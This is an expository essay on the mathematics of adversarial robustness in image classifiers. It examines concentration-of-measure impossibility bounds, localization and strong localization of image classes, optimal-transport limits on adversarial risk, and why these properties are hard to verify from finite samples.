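# Whether natural image datasets are localized in small volumes, and how to test it

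## Why the spread of image classes matters for adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "dog" or "traffic light". The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers first demonstrated the effect in 2013, and it persists in models built to resist it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report the accuracy of four strong robust classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The four classified 71 to 80% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 42 to 62% when an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 4 levels out of 255.

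Most early defences against adversarial examples failed soon after publication, and in 2018 several groups asked whether any defence could succeed. They proved that, under certain assumptions, every classifier must have adversarial examples. The best known of these theorems assume that each class of images spreads widely over the space of possible images. How far they apply to photographs depends on whether photographs spread in this way, which is an empirical question.

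### Images as points in a cube

A digital colour image of 64 × 64 pixels is a list of n = 3 × 64 × 64 = 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. Dividing each number by 255, the highest level, puts it between 0 and 1, so every possible picture of that size is a point in the n-dimensional cube [0,1]ⁿ. Almost all of these pictures look like static. The cube has volume 1, so the volume of a region is its share of all possible pictures.

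The class distribution of dogs is the probability distribution from which pictures of dogs are drawn. Its density at a point is the probability per unit of volume there, and U is the highest density that a class reaches anywhere. U is 1 for a class spread evenly over the entire cube and at least 1,000 for a class confined to a thousandth of the cube's volume. A classifier divides the cube into decision regions, one for each class.

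The perturbation size ε is the Euclidean length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all n values. The mean squared error m = ε²/n is also useful because ε grows with n even when each value changes by the same amount. With m = 0.0001, a typical value changes by √0.0001 = 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. For a 64 × 64 colour picture, this gives ε ≈ 1.11, while the cube's diagonal is √n ≈ 111.

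### Concentration of measure

The ε-expansion of a region is the region plus every point within distance ε of it. If the region fills half the cube, a small ε adds only a thin layer in three dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions it adds nearly all of the other half.

This is less strange given that nearly all of a high-dimensional cube's volume can lie close to a plane that cuts it in half (own calculation). One such plane passes through the centre of the 12,288-dimensional cube, at right angles to the main diagonal. A random point's signed distance from this plane is (S − n/2)/√n, where S is the sum of its n values. Each value has variance 1/12, so the distance also has variance 1/12, and its standard deviation is 0.29 for any n. More than 99.9% of the volume therefore lies within 1 unit of the plane, although the cube's diagonal is 111 units long.

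No other way of halving the cube does much better. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves that the ε-expansion of any region with at least half the volume fills at least 1 − exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube, which is 99.3% at ε = 1. The proof starts from a classical result that identifies which sets grow least when expanded under the normal distribution. Replacing each normally distributed coordinate by its percentile turns the normal distribution into the uniform one on the cube and shortens every distance by a factor of at least √(2π) ≈ 2.5. The lower bound on growth in the normal case therefore carries over to the cube.

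This behaviour is called concentration of measure. Slightly enlarging any set of noticeable probability makes it cover almost all the probability. Whether this happens depends on both the distribution and how distance is measured. The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere and the normal distribution both have this property.

### From geometry to unavoidable errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem with a fully known data distribution in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained a neural network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point came from. After 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a search for errors along the inner sphere found misclassified points at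 an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Their theorem explains how a classifier can make very few errors and still have one close to a typical point. Suppose it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. Those errors are farthest from a random point, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap with a small share of the surface extends almost to the equator. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and n is the number of dimensions. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10, and doubling the distance would require an error rate of about two in a million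 (own calculation). The team trained 60 networks of widely different designs, and all of them came close to the limit.

The result covers only classifiers that make some errors. A perfect classifier exists for the two spheres, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. They also doubted that real images behave like the sphere. For MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, they constructed a set that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest of the data. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3 from the data. The network was therefore much more vulnerable to small changes in an image than its error rate required.

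*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument beyond the sphere. Take any set holding at least half the probability and expand it by a distance b. Let α(b) be the largest share of probability that can remain outside the expanded set. Concentration of measure means that α falls quickly as b grows. Suppose a classifier's error region has probability greater than α(b₁). Expanding that region by b₁ must cover more than half the probability. Otherwise, the uncovered points would hold at least half, and expanding them by b₁ would leave out at most α(b₁), so the expansion would reach into the error region. This is impossible because the uncovered points all lie further than b₁ from that region. Expanding by a further b₂ then leaves at most α(b₂) uncovered.

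For the uniform distribution on the cube, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues puts α just below 0.01 at a distance of 0.95 (own calculation, like the figures in the next two sentences). A classifier that errs on 1% of the cube therefore has an error within 1.9 of at least 99% of all points. In a 64 × 64 colour picture, a change of that size is about 4.4 levels per value. The theorem applies to any distribution with concentration of measure, but Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images have such a distribution.

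### The Shafahi bound

Shafahi and colleagues removed the need for an initial error by counting a changed image as adversarial whenever the classifier no longer gives it the class of the original. Their theorem therefore covers perfect classifiers too. With two or more classes, at least one has a decision region that fills at most half the cube. The rest of the cube then fills at least half, so its ε-expansion has a volume of at least 1 − exp(−πε²)/(2πε). An image of the class is safe only if it lies outside this expansion, so the safe points have a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Since the density of the class never exceeds U, an image drawn from the class is safe with probability at most U times that volume.

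The theorem as printed has −2πε² in the exponent, which is a slip. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected it from the proof and rewrote the bound in terms of mean squared error. For an image drawn from the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong outright, or gets it wrong after some change of mean squared error m or less, is at least

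1 − U · exp(−πnm) / (2π√(nm)).

For a class spread evenly over the cube, U = 1. With n = 12,288 and m = 0.0001, nm = 1.2288 and √(nm) = 1.1085 (own calculation). The exponential is exp(−3.860) = 0.0211 and the denominator is 6.965, so their ratio is 0.0030. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives a probability of at least about 0.997 for a change of about 2.5 levels per value. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, the subtracted term drops to about 10⁻²².

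This example makes the theorem look somewhat stronger than it is, because a class spread over the entire cube cannot fit in a decision region half that size, so at least half of its images are misclassified before any attack. A fairer case has two classes, each spread evenly over its own half of the cube. A perfect classifier then exists, U equals 2, and the bound still gives 0.994. But the changed point now actually belongs to the other class, so the theorem shows that the two classes are close enough for a tiny step to lead from one into the other. Photographs of dogs and trucks are not like that, which hints that the assumption of even spread fits them poorly.

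The bound is also much weaker for attacks that limit the largest change to any single value, the kind used in the ImageNet figures above. The formula is the same, but ε now stands for that largest change. Only values of ε below 1 are of interest, and in that range the bound stays weak however large n becomes.

### Density and localization

Everything in the formula except U is chosen by the attacker or fixed by the image size. U depends on the data, and it does not have to be large for the bound to fail. In the worked case, the subtracted term reaches 1 once U reaches 331, and the bound then guarantees nothing. A class spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.9995 instead of 1 already exceeds that value, because its density is 0.9995 to the power −12,288, or about 467 (own calculation). Such a class leaves unused only the top eighth of one level in each colour value.

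Localization makes U large. A class distribution is localized, with rate a and missing mass δ, if some set holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability and has a volume of at most C·exp(−an), where C is a constant. Any class meets this definition at a single image size if C is large enough, so the definition is informative only when C is moderate or when the class is considered across many sizes. Somewhere in the set, the density must be at least the set's probability divided by its volume, so U ≥ (1 − δ)·exp(an)/C. If a is larger than πm, this lower limit on U grows faster than the bound's factor exp(−πnm) shrinks, and the bound is vacuous for large n. For m = 0.0001, this happens when a exceeds about 0.0003.

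However, a classifier can still be vulnerable when the bound is uninformative. If the two classes that each fill half the cube are shrunk to fit a cube with sides of 0.99 (own calculation), U rises to about 10⁵⁴ and the bound becomes useless. But only the scale has changed, and applying the theorem inside the smaller cube again gives a probability of about 0.994. Localization removes one proof that robustness is impossible, but a robust classifier also needs classes that lie far enough apart, which is the additional condition in strong localization.

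Shafahi and colleagues proved that if each pixel in MNIST is replaced with a b × b block of identical pixels, the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b. The number of values grows by b², so the mean squared error of that perturbation stays the same. Higher dimension alone therefore does not reduce robustness, because U rises just fast enough to offset it. They also compared MNIST enlarged to 56 × 56 with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The two have nearly the same number of values, 3,136 and 3,072, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, even after training on adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this at least partly to CIFAR-10 having a lower U. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment measured particular trained classifiers and nobody measured U.

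If images lie on a surface of lower dimension inside the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues replied that adding a little random noise to every image gives the class a positive volume, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy images. This makes U finite but not useful, because noise of up to 0.01 in either direction on each value allows densities as high as 50ⁿ, and no change that fits inside the cube could offset a density of that order (own calculation).

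The objection that real images may not satisfy the premise appeared early. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that such arguments need natural images to lie near the edge of the region they occupy, and that the arguments fail if the images lie at its centre. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent work on deep learning theory, calls the theorem for the sphere "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

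### Two opposite uses of "concentrated"

These papers use "concentrated" in different senses, with opposite implications for robustness. For Mahloujifar and colleagues, a concentrated space is one with concentration of measure, and classifiers on it cannot be robust unless their error is vanishingly small. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, call a distribution concentrated when most of its probability lies in an exponentially small volume, which is localization, and they prove that a robust classifier requires it. Shafahi and colleagues, whose proof relies on concentration of measure, use the word to mean high density when they write that highly concentrated datasets can be relatively safe.

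The following year, in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) changed their term from "concentrated" to "localized". They explain how localization differs from concentration of measure using a uniform distribution on a smaller cube of side s. The cube's volume is sⁿ, so the distribution is localized at rate ln(1/s), which increases as s shrinks. The same distribution also has concentration of measure, to the same degree for every s, when distance is the number of values changed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues follow the newer usage, but *Concave Certificates* (2026) still treats "concentrated" and "localized" as synonyms.

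### The puzzle of human vision

The bound of Shafahi and colleagues holds for any rule that assigns a class to every point of the cube, not just for neural networks, and a person sorting photographs roughly follows such a rule. If photographs were spread evenly over the cube, nearly every one would have a version, different by two or three levels per value, that a person would put in the wrong class. This does not seem to happen. In their 2023 paper, Pal and colleagues describe people as very good, though imperfect, robust classifiers of natural images, and they start from this apparent conflict with the theorems. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) also describes human perception as robust to attacks that harm neural networks.

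The evidence for human robustness is incomplete. Attackers compute perturbations against a network whose inner workings they can inspect, then observe that people are unaffected. Nobody can run the same computation on a human visual system, so we don't know how people would respond to the worst possible perturbation. People can also decline to answer, which the theorem does not allow. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier with a "don't know" option can escape the bound by leaving most of the cube unlabelled, although an attacker could then try to push images into the unlabelled part. Even with these reservations, a failure rate above 99% at two or three levels per value is hard to reconcile with everyday experience, in which compression and camera noise constantly alter pictures without changing what people see in them.

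Networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples for reasons other than the ones in the theorems, so their vulnerability does not show that the theorems describe photographs. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, applied the same kind of geometry to the network's weights and assumed nothing about how the data are distributed. For any fixed input, with high probability, a relatively small perturbation changes the classification made by a convolutional network with random weights. Networks could therefore be vulnerable on photographs where another classifier would be robust.

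## What a robust classifier requires of the data

Whether a robust classifier exists for a given set of image classes depends on how the classes are distributed, not on how anyone trains a network. In 2023 Pal and colleagues proved that the data must be localized if a robust classifier exists (Theorem 2.1), and that a robust classifier must exist if the data are strongly localized (Theorem 3.1). Strong localization also requires a minimum distance between the classes, and it comes close to describing exactly the data for which robust classifiers exist.

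Both theorems concern an attacker who can change any image by a distance of up to ε. A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if this attacker can make it fail on at most a fraction δ of images. These failures include images the classifier gets wrong without any change.

### Theorem 2.1: robustness implies localization

Pal and colleagues scale their images to lie in the n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and assume that no change of size ε can push an image out of the ball. Under these assumptions, if an (ε, δ)-robust classifier exists, at least one class is localized with rate ε and missing mass δ. The constant C is the volume of that class's decision region. If there are K equally common classes, every class is localized with rate ε and missing mass at most Kδ.

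The proof starts from the classifier's overall failure rate, which is the average of its failure rates on the separate classes, weighted by how common each class is. At least one class must therefore have a failure rate of δ or less. If the K classes are equally common, each class's failure rate has weight 1/K in the average, so none can exceed Kδ.

Suppose a class has a failure rate of at most δ, and let A be its decision region. Because of the margin, an image of this class is safe from the attacker exactly when every point within ε of it lies in A. Without the margin, an image near the surface of the ball could be safe only because the attacker cannot move it outside the ball. The points whose surroundings within ε lie entirely in A form the ε-shrinkage of A, which is what remains after removing a layer of thickness ε from all sides. The shrinkage contains all the safe images, so it holds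 at least 1 − δ of the class's probability.

It remains to show that the shrinkage has a small volume. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result in geometry, concerns the set E + F of all sums of a point in E and a point in F:

Vol(E + F)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(E)^(1/n) + Vol(F)^(1/n).

The n-th root turns a volume into something like a length, and the inequality means that these lengths at least add up. Let E be the shrinkage of A, and let F be a ball of radius ε. Every sum of a point in E and a point in F lies in A, by the definition of the shrinkage, so the left side is at most Vol(A)^(1/n). The ball F has an n-th root volume of ε times that of the unit ball, which is at least ε·Vol(A)^(1/n) because A lies inside the unit ball. Rearranging gives

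Vol(shrinkage) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) · Vol(A).

Taking a layer off A therefore reduces its "length" by at least the fraction ε, and in n dimensions this reduction compounds n times. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, at most 0.003% of A's volume remains.

Pal and colleagues apply the theorem to the puzzle of human vision. If people are robust classifiers of photographs, then photographs must be localized. The strength of this inference depends on how much localization the theorem requires, which depends on C. Pal and colleagues noted in 2024 that the localization parameters implied by human vision are unknown.

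### Why the constant C matters

If 95% of the pictures are dogs and 5% are cats, a classifier that labels every picture "dog" has a failure rate of 5% under any attack. Its decision region is the entire domain, so C is as large as it can be and the theorem gives only weak localization. Pal and colleagues regard this weak conclusion as correct, since some simple distributions are barely localized and still allow very robust classifiers.

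The choice of domain matters more, because the volume of a unit ball shrinks extremely fast as the dimension rises. For n = 12,288 it is about exp(−3.29n), or 10^−17,556 (own calculation, like the rest of this subsection). With C set to 1, every distribution inside the ball is localized at a rate of 3.29, whether or not it allows a robust classifier. Since ε is below 1 in this setting, the theorem's rate of ε is informative only when C is itself tiny, like the volume of the ball.

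Even then, the margin accounts for nearly all of the localization. If no image lies within ε of the unit ball's surface, all images lie in a smaller ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is (1 − ε)ⁿ times that of the unit ball. This is already localization at rate ε, with C equal to the volume of the unit ball, and it doesn't depend on a classifier. The theorem improves on this bound by replacing the volume of the ball with that of a decision region. Since K regions share the ball, at least one of them has no more than 1/K of its volume. For 1,000 equally common classes, the guaranteed gain is a factor of 1,000, which at n = 12,288 increases the rate by only 0.0006.

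The theorem has the same problem when applied to ordinary images. The cube of possible images fits into the unit ball if its sides are scaled down to 2/√n. A change with mean squared error m then has length 2√m, or 0.02 for m = 0.0001, and the theorem implies that at least one class lies in a set with at most exp(−0.02n) of the ball's volume. But the entire scaled cube has only about exp(−0.73n) of the ball's volume, so every possible class of images meets the condition, even one made of static. A useful requirement for photographs has to compare the class with the cube rather than the ball.

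### Theorem 3.1: strong localization implies robustness

Localization alone cannot guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes might occupy the same small set. Nobody could then tell them apart even without an attacker. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on distance. The data are strongly localized, with parameters (ε, δ, η), if there is a set S_k for each class k such that

- S_k holds at least 1 − δ of the probability of class k, and
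- at most η of the probability of class k lies within 2ε of the sets belonging to the other classes.

By Theorem 3.1, an (ε, δ + η)-robust classifier then exists. To prove this, Pal and colleagues expand every S_k by ε and give label k to each point that lies in the expansion of S_k but in no other set's expansion. They give the remaining points label 1, though any label would work.

Suppose an image x of class k lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from all the other sets. The attacker moves it to a point x′ at most ε away, so x′ is in the expansion of S_k. If x′ were also in the expansion of another set, some point of that set would be within ε of x′ and therefore within 2ε of x, which contradicts the choice of x. So x′ has the label k, and the attack fails. Images that fail either condition make up at most δ + η of the class.

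The proof guarantees that a classifier exists but gives no way to find the sets. Pal and colleagues suggest that the sets for "dog" and "cat" may be so complex that a trained network learns only an approximation. Such an approximation could classify most photographs correctly and still leave adversarial examples everywhere.

The argument uses how much probability each set holds and how far apart the sets are, but not their volume. The definition describes each class as localized on its set without fixing a rate or a constant C, so "localized" adds no requirement. In 2024, Pal and colleagues extended the theorem to any measure of distance with essentially the same proof, which needs only the triangle inequality.

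An example from Pal and colleagues shows that a robust classifier can exist even when the classes are not exponentially small in any useful sense. The domain is an n-dimensional cube with values between −1 and 1. Class 1 fills a slab of thickness e^(−α) around the plane where the first value is 0, and class 2 fills a similar slab around the plane where the second value is 0. The slabs cross, so some images are ambiguous. An image of class 1 is at risk only if its second value is within e^(−α)/2 + 2ε of 0, which has probability e^(−α)/2 + 2ε. With α = 5 and ε = 0.02, the failure rate is at most 4.3%, and each class fills 0.34% of the cube however large n becomes (own calculation). Pal and colleagues give the localization rate of the slabs as α/n − 1, which is negative once n exceeds α.

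### Two classes on a sphere

Pal and colleagues also constructed an example of localized data to which the earlier impossibility theorems do not apply. The data lie on the unit sphere in n dimensions, where the distance between two points is the angle between them. Class 1 lies entirely within an angle of 0.1 of a fixed point P. Its density is proportional to 1/sinⁿ⁻²(θ), where θ is the angle from P. This exactly offsets the greater area of the sphere at larger angles, so θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common.

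In Shafahi and colleagues' version of the bound for the sphere, the highest density of the class again multiplies the term that shrinks with n. The density of class 1 has no upper limit near P, so the bound guarantees nothing. Yet a simple classifier that cuts the sphere with a flat plane at θ = 0.1 does fairly well. An image of class 1 is at risk if its angle from P exceeds 0.1 − ε, which happens with probability ε/0.1. Almost no images of class 2 are at risk, because nearly all lie near the equator, far from P. The total failure rate is therefore about 5ε, or 10% for ε = 0.02. At ε = 0.1, every image of class 1 is at risk and the rate reaches 50%.

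That classifier is far from the best one (own calculation). Let S₁, for class 1, be the whole cap around P, and let S₂, for class 2, be all points more than 0.1 + 2ε from P. The construction in Theorem 3.1 then puts the boundary at θ = 0.1 + ε instead of 0.1. No image of class 1 is at risk, and an image of class 2 is at risk only if it lies within 0.1 + 2ε of P. In 100 dimensions, with ε = 0.5, this affects about one image of class 2 in a million. Moving the boundary into the empty space around class 1 gives near-perfect robustness to changes five times as large as those that make the first classifier fail on all of class 1.

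Class 2 covers almost the entire sphere, so it is not localized. This does not contradict Theorem 2.1, because a sphere has no edge, so the margin assumption has no counterpart there. The example shows that the second part of the theorem, that each of several equally common classes must be localized, depends on the margin. In general, one class can be spread very widely and still be robustly recognizable if the others occupy small, distant regions.

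### The converse: every robust classifier separates the classes

Pal and colleagues proved that strong localization is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Its necessity follows from a short argument (own calculation). Suppose a classifier is (ε, δ)-robust. Let S_k be the set of points for which the classifier gives the label k everywhere within distance ε. If a point in S_j and a point in S_k, for different classes j and k, were 2ε or less apart, their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need both labels, which is impossible. Any two of these sets are therefore more than 2ε apart.

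The images of class k outside S_k are exactly those on which the attacker can succeed. With K equally common classes, they make up at most Kδ of the class. Since S_k is more than 2ε from the other sets, any image of class k within 2ε of those sets is also outside S_k, so these images also make up at most Kδ of the class. The data are therefore strongly localized with parameters (ε, Kδ, Kδ).

Strong localization and the existence of a robust classifier are therefore nearly equivalent, and exactly equivalent when δ = 0. For larger δ, converting a robust classifier into strong localization and back weakens the guarantee. With ten classes and δ = 0.01, the converse gives strong localization with parameters (ε, 0.1, 0.1), from which Theorem 3.1 guarantees only a failure rate of at most 20%. The bound is weaker because the derivation replaces an average over classes with the worst possible class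 and then counts the same images twice. The classifier built from the sets S_k actually handles every image in them correctly, so its failure rate is no higher than that of the original classifier.

Much of this was known before the 2023 paper. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) shows that the regions where a classifier is robust at radius r, one for each label, are at least 2r apart. Among all sets with this separation, it selects those that hold the most probability, then assigns each set's label to every point within r of that set. The result is the most robust classifier for the distribution. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) requires the distance to be strictly greater than 2r, so that no midpoint is exactly r from both sets. It calls the resulting classifier the robust counterpart of the Bayes optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors when there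 is no attacker. Neither construction places any condition on volume.

### Why the distance must be 2ε

Pal and colleagues hoped to relax the separation from 2ε to ε, and attributed the extra ε to their method of proof. They argued that a small change to a picture of a cat does not turn it into a picture of a dog. This would mean that few dog pictures lie within ε of a clear cat picture, and vice versa.

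The midpoint argument shows that the relaxed condition does not guarantee a robust classifier. Suppose each class consists of a single image, and the two images are 1.5ε apart. Neither is within ε of the other, so the relaxed condition holds perfectly. But the attacker can move either image to the midpoint, which is 0.75ε from both, and the classifier must give that point one label. Whichever label it chooses, the attacker can always make it misclassify the other class, so the failure rate is at least 50% if the classes are equally common. For a classifier to be robust, slightly altered cats must stay recognizable as cats, and no picture can be a slight alteration of both a cat and a dog.

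For two equally common classes, Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, calculated the lowest failure rate that any classifier can achieve. Their formula compares the classes by matching the images of one with the images of the other. Among all possible matchings, choose the one with the fewest pairs more than 2ε apart, and let D be the share of such pairs. The lowest possible failure rate is

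½ (1 − D).

One direction follows from the midpoint argument, because at least one image in each pair that is 2ε or less apart must be at risk. For the other direction, Pydi and Jog used Strassen's theorem, which turns the search for the best matching into a search for the best set. D equals the largest value of p₁(S) − p₀(S expanded by 2ε), where the first term is the share of class 1 that lies in the set S and the second is the share of class 0 that lies within 2ε of S. D is large only if some set holds most of class 1 and has little of class 0 nearby, which is strong localization in another form. If every image can be matched with one from the other class at most 2ε away, D is 0 and no classifier does better than a coin toss, as with the two images above.

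Pal and colleagues call this line of work complementary to theirs, because it covers two classes while Theorem 3.1 covers any number. They also argue that small volumes are implicit in it. For two classes, however, the formula gives the exact answer while Theorem 3.1 gives a bound, and the formula depends on volume only through the distances between images.

### How small the classes must be in the cube

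Large sets in a high-dimensional cube cannot be far apart, so requiring separation also limits volume, even though volume is not a condition of its own. This limit can be computed for ordinary images, with values between 0 and 1 and an attacker who must keep them in that range (own calculation).

At most one class can have a decision region that fills more than half the cube. For every other class, the inequality behind the bound of Shafahi and colleagues limits the volume of the safe points to

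exp(−πnm) / (2π√(nm)).

If an (ε, δ)-robust classifier exists for K equally common classes, then each class, with at most one exception, has at least 1 − Kδ of its probability in a set of this volume. These classes are therefore localized at rate πm, with C = 1/(2π√(nm)). This is a version of Theorem 2.1 for the cube that needs no margin. For m = 0.0001, the rate is about 0.0003, and C is 0.14 at 64 × 64 pixels.

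The Shafahi bound also becomes uninformative beyond this rate, because both thresholds come from the same inequality. Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version for classifiers that never fail. If a class covers a volume of at least ½·exp(−πε²) and its decision region fills less than half the cube, at least one of its images has an adversarial example within ε. This minimum volume also shrinks at rate πm.

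The required rate cannot be raised much further. The plane through the centre of the cube at right angles to its main diagonal again provides an example. If one class is spread evenly over the points more than ε from the plane on one side, and another over the corresponding points on the other side, the plane separates them with perfect robustness. With ε = 1.11, which is 3.84 times the standard deviation of a random point's distance from the plane, each class fills about 1/16,000 of the cube. For large n, the volume shrinks at a rate of about 6m, so the true requirement lies between πm and 6m.

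This example also shows why the rate in Theorem 2.1 cannot be carried over from the ball to the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate the theorem with one symbol for both the perturbation size and the localization rate, and apply it to images in the cube. Taken literally, their version would require a localization rate of 1.11 for a perturbation size of 1.11, which means a volume no larger than that of a cube with sides of 0.33. The two classes on either side of the plane are robustly separable at that perturbation size, yet each has more than 10^5,900 times that volume.

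The relevant threshold for photographs is πm. A stricter requirement follows if one keeps the margin and repeats the Brunn–Minkowski argument inside the cube, but the margin is too restrictive for photographs. The n-th root of the unit ball's volume is close to √(2πe/n), or 4.13/√n. Multiplying by ε = √(nm) gives a required rate of about 4.13√m, or 0.04 for m = 0.0001. The margin requires every value of every image to be at least ε from both 0 and 1, which is possible only if ε is no larger than ½. At 64 × 64 pixels and m = 0.0001, ε is 1.11, so no image in the cube has such a margin and the figure of 0.04 does not apply. The stricter requirement could apply at this image size only for m below about 0.00002, a change of roughly one level per value. Even then, the margin alone would confine the images to a cube with sides of 1 − 2ε, a much higher rate of localization than the argument adds.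 Photographs with pure black or pure white areas violate the margin however small ε is.

Pal and colleagues met the same difficulty in 2024 when they studied attackers who can change only a few values of an image, but by any amount. Changing a single value can move an image to the edge of the cube, so the margin argument fails. They used concentration of measure instead. If a classifier is robust to changes in up to k values, all but a share δ of at least one class lies in a set of volume at most C·exp(−k²/n), where C is 1 divided by the share of the cube outside the class's decision region. As that region grows to fill the cube, C grows without limit, so the bound again allows a classifier that always gives the same answer. If the region fills half of a 12,288-dimensional cube, robustness to changes in 1% of the values requires only that the class fit into 58% of the cube, while robustness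 to changes in 10% requires it to fit into a volume of about 10⁻⁵³ (own calculation).

Volumes this small are easy to reach in high dimensions. For m = 0.0001, the earlier example of a cube with sides of 0.9995 meets the requirement at both 64 × 64 and 224 × 224 pixels. A class that small may still touch its neighbours, so measuring volume can rule out a robust classifier if the class is too large, but cannot establish that one exists. Its existence depends on whether nearly all the images of each class are more than 2ε from nearly all the images of the others.

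## Why strong localization cannot be verified from samples alone

Strong localization is nearly equivalent to the existence of a robust classifier, so testing photographs directly for strong localization would also show whether a robust classifier can exist for them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a test "generally an intractable problem for real-world image distributions", but they offer no proof and turn to attacks on trained networks instead. Five obstacles support their claim. Restricting the kind of set considered removes some of them. The emptiness of high-dimensional space is harder to overcome, because distributions with and without robust classifiers can produce samples that look the same.

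### Nobody knows the sets

The definition requires a set S_k for each class k but does not say how to find it. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) when they estimated concentration of measure from image datasets. The calculation seems to require the density of the distribution, but a dataset provides only samples. Even if the density were known, they would still have to find the best set among all subsets of the space.

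For localization alone, the density would be enough to find the best set. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) studies the smallest set that holds a given share of the probability, which consists of the points where the density exceeds some level. No such threshold rule gives the best sets for strong localization. A region where dog pictures are dense may lie within 2ε of many cat pictures, and including it in the set for dogs then raises η for cats. The best set for each class therefore depends on the sets for all the others.

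A 32 × 32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, has n = 3,072 values. Halving every side of the cube produces 2^3072 cells, or about 10^925 (own calculation), and every collection of these cells is a candidate set. Scott and Nowak prove that sets built from such cells converge to the smallest possible set if the number of images grows faster than the number of cells.

### Every finite sample passes

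Let S_k be the set of sampled images of class k. These sets have zero volume and together contain the entire sample. If r is the smallest distance between two images of different classes, then for any ε < r/2, no image lies within 2ε of another class's set. Any dataset that never lists the same image under two classes is therefore strongly localized with δ = η = 0.

Pal and colleagues ran a check of this kind on the CIFAR-10 test images. They ranked the images by distance to their nearest neighbour, kept the most isolated, and computed the separation and the share of images kept. Theorem 3.1 then guarantees a robust classifier, but only for the empirical distribution, which gives equal probability to each image in the dataset and none to any other. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the distribution of real photographs might be arbitrarily complex.

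A new photograph will almost never coincide with a stored one, so if the sets contained only the stored images, δ estimated on held-out images would be close to 1. The sets have to be large enough to contain new images of their own class while staying away from the other classes, and a sample does not show how to extend them into the space between its points.

### Choosing a set and measuring it on the same images

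Held-out images give a good estimate of the probability of a set fixed in advance. With 1,000 of them, the share that falls inside the set is within about 4 percentage points of the true probability, at 95% confidence (own calculation). But a search compares many sets and keeps the one that looks best, and that set may look best only by chance on the images used in the search. Ruling this out requires uniform convergence, which means that the observed shares are close to the true probabilities for all sets in the family at once.

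Whether it holds depends on how flexible the family is. The usual measure is the VC dimension V, the largest number of points that sets in the family can divide in every possible way. Scott and Nowak consider the set of smallest volume that appears to hold a share α of the probability, within a tolerance t, in a sample of N images. They prove that the chance of this set holding less than α − 2t, or having more volume than the smallest set in the family that really holds α, is at most

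8 · N^V · exp(−Nt²/128).

The family of all balls in n dimensions has V = n + 1. For n = 3,072 and t = 0.05, the bound falls below 1 only when N reaches about 3.5 billion images of a single class (own calculation). CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class. The constants in the formula are loose, so fewer images might be enough in practice, but a single ball is a very crude description of a class.

The problem is worse for richer families of sets. Scott and Nowak note that a family able to approximate every set has infinite VC dimension. In classification, according to Devroye and Lugosi (1995), this means that for any learning method and sample size, there is a distribution for which the family contains a perfect classifier but the method's expected error exceeds a fixed constant.

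Strong localization also depends on the probability of each set's expansion, so uniform convergence must hold for the expanded sets too. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that convergence for the original sets does not guarantee this. An artificial family gives a counterexample (own calculation). The construction starts with any number of images that are more than 2ε apart. Each group of these images defines a set, which contains one point within ε of each image in the group, and no point is used for two groups. No two sets share a point, so the family has a VC dimension of only 1. But after expansion by ε, each set contains exactly the images in its group, so the expanded sets divide the images in every possible way.

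Theorists have bounded the complexity of the family of sets defined by neural networks of a given size, but not the complexity of those sets' expansions. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried such sets anyway, they found a large gap between results on the images used in the search and results on other images.

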